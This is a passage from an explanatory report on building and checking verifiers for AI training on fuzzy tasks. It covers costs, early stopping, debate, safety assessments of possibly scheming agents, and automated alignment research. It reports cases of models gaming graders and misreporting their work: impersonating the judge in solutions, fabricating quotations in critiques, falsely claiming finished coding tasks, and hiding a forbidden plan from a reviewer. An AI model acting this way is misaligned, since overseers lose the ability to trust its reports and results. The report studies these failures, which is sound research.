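Gao and colleagues' formula suggests why updating the reward should help. If a developer retrains the reward model k times on fresh feedback and each version works as well as the first, the policy can move k times as far before quality peaks. Assuming that later versions work equally well is optimistic, because the remaining mistakes may be harder for raters to spot. A revised rubric also covers only the tricks that someone has noticed, and its new criteria may be exploitable too.

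### Held-out panels and early stopping

A held-out panel can reveal a decline that the training score hides, as it did in both Scale AI experiments. It remains useful only while developers keep it out of training, and even its scores can reveal much about what it rewards. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote instructions for a poem-writing model. They saw a judge's scores for the poems but not its rubric. In one run with a budget of 1,000 scores, Claude Fable 5 closed 91% of the gap between having no guidance and seeing the rubric.

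Checking a panel's score a few times during training reveals much less than that. But a developer who keeps adjusting training until the score rises is also optimising against the panel. Keeping a second panel for a single final check would help. Neither panel would catch mistakes it shares with the training verifier, so human experts should do some of the final checks.

Early stopping needs a signal that quality has peaked. The training score doesn't provide one, because in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs it was highest at or near the end. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge, called the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view. The same policy then calculates how likely those responses are, per token, with and without the rubric:

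gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, because seeing the rubric makes these responses more likely. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to produce the same responses without seeing the rubric. Those responses are a good target for training, because even before training the medical model scored 75% with the panel when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, it scored at most 38% during training under the weak verifier.

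Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. For three policy sizes trained with the weak medical verifier, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points of panel score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training score peaked. The gap takes little compute to measure and worked well as a stopping signal in these runs, although the amount it saved was small.

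However, developers can't use the gap to detect a bad rubric, because it measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers match the ones it writes when shown that rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have continued. Judges without the rubric rated the resulting model a full point below the original.

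## What verifiers cost to build and run

The money spent on a verifier goes to writing the task and its grading standard, paying experts to rate outputs, running the checks, and repairing or replacing checks that models have exploited or outgrown. Sellers usually bundle a task with its grader, so public prices rarely separate the two.

### Tasks and environments

Developers often buy tasks together with an environment, the software in which the model acts, such as a copy of a shopping website. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about this trade for Epoch AI's newsletter around the start of 2026. Some worked at startups that sell environments and tasks, and others at AI labs, which buy them and also build their own.

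| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex software tasks | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

Sellers benefit when buyers expect high prices, but a researcher at one of the newer labs confirmed the range for tasks. The $300,000 figure comes from a single interviewee. The website price comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The article also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these website copies and that buyers reuse them for later models.

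An expensive environment can be good value if it supports many tasks. If each supports 300 tasks, a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, and a $20,000 website adds $67. Programming environments often hold one task each, because setting up a project's code is fairly cheap.

Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The difference is about what a seller would lose by giving up three or four other customers.

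Programming tasks can also come from existing records. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 pull requests and kept 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would cost between $4 million and $43 million. The pipeline checks that at least one test fails before the original fix and that the failing tests pass after it. As with *UI-Mate*, this catches broken tests but not narrow ones.

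Total spending is growing quickly. Reuters' *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that annualised revenue at Snorkel, which sells training data and environments, grew from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year. Annualised revenue at Mercor, which hires experts to train and evaluate models, reached $2 billion in July 2026, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Both figures include revenue from data unrelated to verifiers.

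Developers still spend far more on compute than on environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would be less than a tenth of a year's spending on such compute.

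### When a cheap task wastes money

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay much more per task because training on a task costs more than buying it. They wrote this for Mechanize, which says in *Introducing GBA Eval* that it makes training and evaluation environments with top AI labs. The company therefore gains if labs follow this advice.

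Their calculation has four inputs:

- 500,000 tokens per attempt
- $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time
- 64 attempts at each task per training run
- five runs that use the task

At the 500,000 tokens per attempt forecast for 2026, each attempt costs $7.50, each run $480, and all five runs $2,400. In August 2025 a typical attempt used about 100,000 tokens, which gives a cost of roughly $500 per task.

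The $15 is the price customers pay, not the cost of the compute. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If a similar share applied here, the compute would cost about $350 per task instead of $2,400. Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because a developer could sell the same compute to customers. That is reasonable for a company with more demand than it can serve, and Anthropic describes itself this way in its filing.

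The choice between the two figures can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a developer can buy tasks for $200, of which 30% are broken, or for $1,000, of which 5% are broken. The 30% matches OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro, and the 5% is a guess at what careful work might achieve. Dividing the full cost by the share of tasks that work gives:

| Compute per task | Cost per working task at $200 | Cost per working task at $1,000 |
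|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $3,714 | $3,579 |
| $350 | $786 | $1,421 |

When each task uses $2,400 of compute, the compute wasted on broken cheap tasks slightly exceeds the savings from building them cheaply. At $350 of compute, the cheap tasks clearly cost less overall. They also cost less at $2,400 if the developer notices broken tasks in the first run and drops them. Each broken task then wastes $480 of compute instead of $2,400, so the total cost per working task is $2,891, compared with $3,478 for the more expensive tasks.

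The argument for expensive tasks is therefore strongest when faults go unnoticed, as loose tests often do. A developer may keep using a task with such a fault for all five runs, and the table leaves out the harm done by rewarding bad work.

### Expert ratings

Mercor's experts earn up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider. Outlook Business reports that Mercor pays contractors 60% to 70% of what it bills, so a customer would pay about $150 an hour for an expert who earns $100.

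*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* reports that rating one critique took at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. At $150 an hour, a five-minute rating would cost $12.50 and a half-hour rating would cost $75.

Collecting several ratings and discussing them costs much more. For that project's test set of about 50 critiques, four full sets of ratings would cost $50 to $300 per critique at the same rates, and the eight hours of meetings would add nearly $100 per critique. The total of about $150 to $400 per critique is as much as a developer might pay for a complete training task. These figures estimate what the work would cost on the market, since the raters were colleagues.

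Accuracy requirements multiply this cost. Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.56% takes 540 bad outputs, and labeling each one the way those critiques were labeled would cost about $80,000 to $215,000 in total. Making bad outputs by deliberately damaging good ones avoids most of that cost, since nobody has to debate whether a changed dose is wrong, but it can't entirely replace expert labels.

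### Running the verifier

Running a test suite usually costs little, but a language model that grades against a rubric has to process a lot of text. Suppose a training set has 10,000 prompts, the policy makes 16 attempts at each, and the judge checks 20 criteria separately for every attempt. One pass through the data then takes

10,000 × 16 × 20 = 3.2 million judgements

The pass uses 3.2 billion tokens if each judgement uses about 1,000, which is enough for a prompt, a 500-word answer, one criterion and a short verdict.

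| Judge | Price per million tokens | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | $0.05 | $160 |
| GLM 5.2, a strong open model | About $1 | $3,200 |
| Claude Fable | About $10 | $32,000 |
| Large model at the top of the range | $15 | $48,000 |

The first and last prices come from a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026). The middle two come from Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, which gives Fable's price only as a multiple, 20 times that of a $0.50 model. Providers generally charge less for input than for output, and most of the text a judge processes is input, so the bill for a large model would probably be under $48,000. A judge that reasons at length before each verdict could cost several times more.

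These prices also change quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index in which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September.

Even the expensive judge costs far less than human experts. At one minute per criterion, experts would need about 53,000 hours to make 3.2 million judgements, at a cost of $8 million.

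The simplest way to reduce the bill is to check all 20 criteria at once, so that the judge reads each answer once instead of 20 times. If the criteria and verdicts together take about 1,400 tokens, each attempt uses about 2,200 tokens instead of 20,000, and the cost of the pass falls from $48,000 to about $5,300. However, the judge's verdict on one criterion may influence its verdicts on the others. A builder can measure this effect by grading a sample both ways.

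Using a cheaper judge saves more money but can waste training compute. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the weak judge gave much more false credit than the strong one, so part of the compute used to train the policy went into learning to exploit the weak judge.

For long tasks, the cost depends mostly on how much the judge reads. At $15 per million tokens, for example, a 500,000-token attempt that ends in a short report costs $7.50, and checking the report against 20 criteria costs $0.30. Checking each criterion separately against the whole record of the attempt would cost $150, or 20 times as much as the attempt. Reading the record once for all the criteria would cost about $7.50, still as much as the attempt.

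### Repairs and replacements

A verifier needs more work after the first version. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, and one founder said that checking for it takes many iterations. In programming tasks, for example, a model may search for a published solution or look up later versions of the code that contain the fix. Models have become less prone to this over the past year, but preventing it remains a top priority.

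Repairing old tasks can cost as much as buying new ones. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified involved at least six reviews per problem. If each review took an hour at $150, the audit cost at least $900 per problem, not including repairs.

Developers also have to replace tasks that their models outgrow. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, probably because the model has less left to learn from it and the same compute could go to a harder task. A weak training signal is a less likely reason, since by Bay and Yearick's formula the update at a 70% pass rate is still 92% as strong as at 50%.

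Several interviewees also wanted a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one pass in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never passes may be impossible. One way to check is to have a second expert solve it without seeing the first solution, but that means paying for the work twice.

As models improve, new tasks cost more to build because each replacement has to be harder than the last. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* is fairly relaxed about the similar rise in benchmark costs, and suggests measuring benchmark budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue, which is also growing.

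### Why quality control is harder than finding experts

One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while producing more tasks was the main bottleneck, and that finding experts wasn't that hard. The size of the expert networks supports the claim about finding experts. Minfin reports that Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors in February 2026, and Snorkel has tens of thousands of specialists.

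Quality control is harder because a bad task can look just like a good one. It takes a physician to notice that a rubric rewards the wrong treatment, and someone who knows how models behave to notice that a model could satisfy it with vague advice. Hiring more physicians adds knowledge of the field, but interviewees said that writing good tasks also requires skill at prompting models and a sense of how people use the software.

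Contractors may also use a language model to write the tasks, which defeats much of the purpose of hiring them. A researcher at a newer lab said it was hard to find people who could supervise the work, motivate contractors and check for model-written tasks.

The evidence for this bottleneck comes from a handful of interviews, and companies that sell quality have a reason to say it is scarce. But buyers and sellers both complained about the shortage, and the audits of programming benchmarks and medical rubrics found the kinds of faults that poor quality control would miss.

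Snorkel has experts write the tasks and rubrics and uses AI for much of the quality assurance. The AI checks should catch inconsistencies and broken code cheaply, but they may be less effective at catching loose tests, which OpenAI's engineers flagged more often than its AI-assisted review did.

Erdil and colleagues expected labs to rely less on large numbers of low-paid contractors and more on full-time experts who spend months on a set of tasks. But contracting has kept growing. Mercor paid contractors over $1.5 million a day in February 2026 and over $4 million a day by July. Many of these contractors aren't low-paid, with rates of up to $100 an hour, so labs may be shifting to more skilled workers as predicted, but without employing them full-time.

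When a reliable grader is too hard to build, developers can train on examples instead. One interviewee explained that this method, supervised fine-tuning, needs only one good solution to a task.

### Grading work an engineer has just finished

An expert who has just done a task already knows what a good solution looks like, so checking someone else's attempt takes less time. *benchmarking real work*, a proposal from May 2026, uses this to collect fuzzy programming tasks from ordinary work:

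1. Before starting, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down roughly what the work should achieve.
2. The engineer does the work as usual and saves the result.
3. A language model expands the note into a full task description and drafts criteria for a judge, which the engineer can check.
4. An AI agent attempts the task from the saved starting point.
5. The automated judge grades the attempt, or the engineer does.

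The engineer can simply ask whether the agent's work could replace their own. Under the proposal, each grade is expected to take less than 5% of the time needed to create the task, and the total cost of grading would stay close to the cost of having a person do the task. That allows about 20 grades, or ten hours of grading at half an hour each for a ten-hour task. Clear failures take less time, so the average could be lower.

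The author expects the 5% figure but hasn't measured it. The figure probably rises as the engineer forgets the details, so grading new models a year later could take much longer. An engineer who has just chosen one design may also be too hard on an agent that chose another.

Twenty grades are enough to test several models but too few for training. With 64 attempts in each of five runs, a task needs 320 grades. If each grade takes 5% as long as the original work, grading would take 16 times as long as that work. Training therefore depends on the automated judge, and the engineer mainly contributes by checking its criteria and some of its verdicts while the work is fresh in mind. According to the proposal, writing those criteria is somewhat difficult.

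The post also acknowledges that strategy documents and exploratory research may not suit automated rubrics or quick human grading. It suggests testing the skills they require indirectly, through large projects with a clear goal that an agent can reach only by setting good priorities. Some qualities of ordinary code are also hard to grade. One response to the post, written from the perspective of someone who keeps software running, raises the question of whether a change will break later and wake an engineer at 2am. The person who finished the work that afternoon can't yet know this.

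## Checking work that experts cannot judge reliably

Building a verifier from expert verdicts makes sense only if experts who agree are usually right. In some fields they can agree and still be wrong, and a grader that matches them perfectly will repeat their mistakes. Research on the safety of advanced AI may be one of these fields. The researchers in TASTE agreed only about half the time on which proposals were better, and closer agreement wouldn't have shown that the proposals would work.

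### How a safety assessment can be confidently wrong

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a leading plan for making very capable AI safe, which is to have AI agents do much of the research. The research on each new agent ends in a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the agent, which then helps study and assess its successor.

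According to this argument, the plan could fail even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, because the assessment could look convincing and be badly wrong.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably recognise a bus in a picture, even though they can't easily define what makes it a bus. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A safety assessment contains several such tasks. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm, so they run honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how much they can infer about the real system from the results. They also have to combine many uncertain results into one probability.

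Training an agent on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose the agent's early papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 90. If training removes 95% of those 90 and none of the other 10, 14.5 errors remain on average, and reviewers would catch only 4.5 of them. The papers are much better, but reviewers now catch 31% of the errors instead of 90%.

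AI errors may also look unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, from which the model being tested could infer the test's purpose. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can read carefully. Eventually, some arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow, and then no reviewer could find the errors.

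The evidence for these steps varies. It is well documented that models exploit weak graders in training, which supports the claim about approval. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models present failed work as success, but the developers caught them, so the results are little evidence about errors that nobody can catch. The worry about arguments beyond human understanding is still a prediction.

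In science, later experiments usually expose and correct bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's special relativity led them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety assessments can't rely on such correction, because the mistake could be exposed by a deployed system causing a catastrophe.

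### Counting the same evidence many times

An assessment can also fail even when every paper in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how models work. If that assumption is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails at once.

Suppose each paper reports a test that the new agent passed. An agent that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming agent passes half the time if the theory behind the test is right and every time if the theory is wrong. If each theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, a scheming agent passes any one test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

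If the ten tests rely on ten unrelated theories, a scheming agent passes them all with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. If they share one theory, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10%. The table starts from a 50% chance that the agent is scheming and shows the updated chance after it passes every test.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming, separate theories | Chance of scheming, one shared theory |
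|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

Someone who treats the ten related papers as independent therefore understates the risk by a factor of about 36, even though each paper reports its own uncertainty correctly. Further tests based on the same theory can't bring the risk below 9.1%, but one test based on a different theory would cut it from 9.2% to 5.3%. So a verifier for safety assessments should reward new kinds of evidence much more than additional papers.

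The hard part is knowing which papers share an assumption. Agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, and human reviewers share biases too. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two are correlated, so checking them in pairs isn't enough. An assessor could rely on a few key papers instead, but would then have to trust whoever selected them.

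Shared mistakes also limit panels of small language-model judges, as they did the judges on MATH-500. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%). Three judges that accurate with independent errors would have reached about 97%. Having the models discuss the answers didn't help either. Measuring this required known correct verdicts, which safety assessments don't have.

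### Three kinds of research

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He divides research by how people evaluate it:

- "Number go up" work tries to improve a measured quantity, such as how often a model flatters users.
- Normal empirical science requires judgement about whether an experiment was worth doing and what it means, but further experiments can test that judgement.
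- Conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall safety strategy, offers no such test. People think and argue about it, and never get to see the answer.

Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of evaluating empirical science and a weak record of evaluating conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that does safety research as well as top human experts requires mostly empirical work. Such systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to check conceptual work. He also expects commercial incentives to help, because companies that want AI to design products or cure diseases face similar evaluation problems.

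Carlsmith thinks an AI's work can be hard to check even when it is only as good as a human expert's. People reviewing a colleague's paper usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may lack that evidence about an AI system, so they may need to inspect its work more closely. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, for example by examining a model's internal workings or studying how its behaviour carries over to new situations.

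Both accounts accept that conceptual work is hard to check, but they disagree about how much of the early work has this problem. Carlsmith puts most current safety experiments in the same category as biology or physics. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that such experiments involve many small judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret the results, and the final assessment depends on those choices. Carlsmith agrees that combining the evidence is partly conceptual, but he suspects that people could do that part themselves for the first human-level system.

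Carlsmith's case is stronger for research whose results arrive before anyone relies on them, such as tests of whether a new review method catches planted errors. There is more reason for pessimism about deciding whether to deploy a system, because that depends on how those results transfer to a system nobody has yet used for the work in question.

### Debate and critique

Several methods try to help a weak judge check strong work by shrinking what the judge has to decide. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, the procedure is roughly:

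1. One model gives an answer and the reasoning behind it.
2. A second model, which earns reward by winning, attacks the step it thinks is weakest.
3. The first model replies, and the exchange narrows to a specific disagreement.
4. The judge decides that disagreement, and the winner gets the reward.

Suppose a safety assessment relies on 40 experiments, and the critic objects that one of them used a file called `scheming_test.py`. The judge only has to check the file's name and whether the model could see it. The judge doesn't check the other 39 experiments, assuming that the critic would have attacked them if they had worse flaws.

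Recursive critique applies the same idea in layers. If the judge can't evaluate an objection, another model criticises the objection, and so on until the remaining question is simple enough to check. DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which checks criticisms of mathematical proofs, is one such layer.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of debate in training. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without an answer key. In the debate version, the model being trained also learned to write critiques, which the judge read before voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key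 only to measure accuracy and in one comparison run.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, but its effect after accuracy peaked matters more. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability is valuable on fuzzy tasks, where a developer has no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

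Some of the delay in exploitation may come from the training settings. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver probably changed less per step. This doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a subtle flaw can take more than 150 words to explain. Telling the critic to be an honest broker made no lasting difference, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, although letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches players to exploit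 the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

To be useful, a critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training them. For three pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was 7 to 16 points higher when it heard from a critic than when it heard only from the model that wrote the answer. For the other two, there was no clear difference. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at identifying right answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them.

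Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the number of right answers it rejected hardly changed. A single critique with no further replies gave most of the benefit, which helps anyone on a limited budget. Comparing the critic with the judge before use takes little effort, but it requires problems with known answers. Five pairs are also too few to establish the rule.

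### Whether judges follow the better argument

The main objection to debate is that judges may reward persuasion instead of truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

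This probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. They also never had both sides use tricks. Two models trained against each other would both learn them, so some of the effect might cancel. But it might not cancel exactly, and a policy that wins through jargon is under less training pressure to be right.

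Debate can still help people who start with false beliefs. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), participants chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. It didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the claims (51.3% before, 48.8% after). In an experiment with several judges, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

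The 57.6% is an improvement, but it isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way choice. If the group had 92 people, which fits the percentages, the result is also compatible with chance. Language models were less consistent judges. When researchers didn't give the models prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be noise. A builder can't assume that a protocol tested on people will work with an automated judge, or that one model's result will hold for another.

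Safety assessments pose a further problem that better judges wouldn't solve. Debate works best when a false conclusion requires a false step, because the critic can point to that step. In the example with ten papers, every paper can be right even if the conclusion is false. The critic would have to dispute the claim that the papers are independent, and deciding how much they rely on the same assumption may be as hard as the original question. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily.

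### From easy problems to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalisation leaves the judge's task whole and tries to build a better judge. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect problems with known answers.
2. Train a verifier on attempts at them until its verdicts match the answers.
3. Use the verifier to score attempts at harder problems without known answers.
4. Test it on some hard problems whose answers the builder has kept back.

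The hope is that the verifier learns what a good argument looks like, and not just which answers are common in its training data.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives evidence that a model-based verifier can make hard-to-verify problems useful for training. Policies trained on easy-to-verify problems scored 39.63 when an answer key supplied the reward and 41.18 when a language model did. Policies trained on hard-to-verify problems, with the language model as the verifier and no reference answers, scored 43.41. More than half of the 3.8-point gain over the answer-key policies therefore came from switching to hard-to-verify problems.

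In this experiment, "hard to verify" means only that the answers are complex mathematical expressions that are difficult to compare with a script. A mathematician can still tell whether one is correct. The result supports using model-based verifiers where scripts fail, but it doesn't show that they work when experts can't judge the answers reliably.

A verifier might not need to be as capable as the model it checks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems and then check their own steps. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a verifier that accepted every step would be right exactly as often as the steps were correct, so this result shows only that the models did better than accepting everything.

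Researchers also study the problem by having a weak model supervise a strong one. They often measure success by the performance gap recovered. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on true answers and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the weak labels recovered three-quarters of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents working on this problem outperformed human researchers. But calculating the gap requires true answers, so the agents could be scored only in areas where someone already had them.

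The main objection to easy-to-hard generalisation is that someone has to evaluate a verifier's verdicts on a task to find out whether it has generalised to that task. Bowkis and colleagues consider training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may become very good at predicting a flawed measurement. Checking its predictions against held-out results from the same tests would not reveal the flaw.

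They suggest two kinds of trial that avoid part of this problem. One would use tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't, and test whether a method brings the non-specialists' verdicts closer to the specialists'. The other would use research projects completed after a model's training data ends, whose results people already know. Both would show whether a method extends a judge's ability by one step, but concluding that it keeps working beyond the best specialists would still be an extrapolation.

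### Anthropic's automated researchers

The strongest evidence so far that AI can automate some safety research comes from tasks that avoid these difficulties. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking and obeying malicious instructions hidden in data. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them in runs of about half an hour.

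A separate program scored every method on three to five public benchmarks for the fault. On each benchmark it calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. This penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps gets 32%, although the ordinary average is 55%. The program also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

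The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their leading methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also improved almost all results on Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise, which is a good reason to use several measures of the same fault.

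Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, whereas the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The agents' lower cost may matter more in practice, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

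The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied a benchmark's format or hid a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None became a reported method. The 2.4% is best read as a minimum, because the cases were confirmed by another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which may miss the same things the agents miss.

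In Carlsmith's terms, this is "number go up" research. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* said that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. The later version drops that phrase and removes "Reliably" from the title. The change is sensible because people chose the faults and the benchmarks, and the quality of a fix depends on how good those choices were.

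The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on Petri's alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had optimised directly for Petri, so Petri was not an independent test, unlike in the main experiment.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, or whether the methods damage skills they didn't measure. Their agents also can't work on a fault that has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too rare in earlier models for anyone to build one. The researchers suggest training a model to predict such faults from the history of previous generations. Past faults could be used to grade its predictions during training, but relying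 on its predictions about a more capable model would again mean trusting a verifier on problems harder than the ones it learned from.

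## Are verifiers the bottleneck? The argument premise by premise

Verifiers for fuzzy tasks are hard to specify, easy to exploit and sometimes impossible to check. That limits AI progress only if progress depends on having them. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Models now improve at a skill largely by practising it against feedback.
2. Such practice needs a verifier that is fast, cheap and hard to exploit.
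3. Skill gained on checkable tasks transfers too little to fuzzy ones.
4. Nobody can produce good verifiers for fuzzy tasks quickly, even with AI's help.

All four premises are matters of degree, so the conclusion can be weak or strong. A lack of verifiers may only affect which skills advance first, or it may slow or block progress overall.

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most. Verifiers could be useful and scarce without being the bottleneck if extra compute would help more. The cleanest test would be to train one model with twice as many good verifiers for fuzzy tasks, a second with twice the compute and a third with twice the data, then see which improved most. The experiments below each test a single premise, so the evidence for comparing inputs is mostly what developers choose to buy.

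### How much progress comes from practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a full case for the argument, although Reed warns that he makes some claims flippantly. He argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce systems that are superhuman at everything. He reasons that models get good at what they can practise, and automated researchers confined to a data centre would have few real problems to practise on.

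Reed points to how uneven models' abilities are. Claude can write well about Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy advice, but isn't great at playing it. For most tasks, he says, models learn from text that describes the work or gives advice about it. Programming is an exception because the code they learn from is the work itself.

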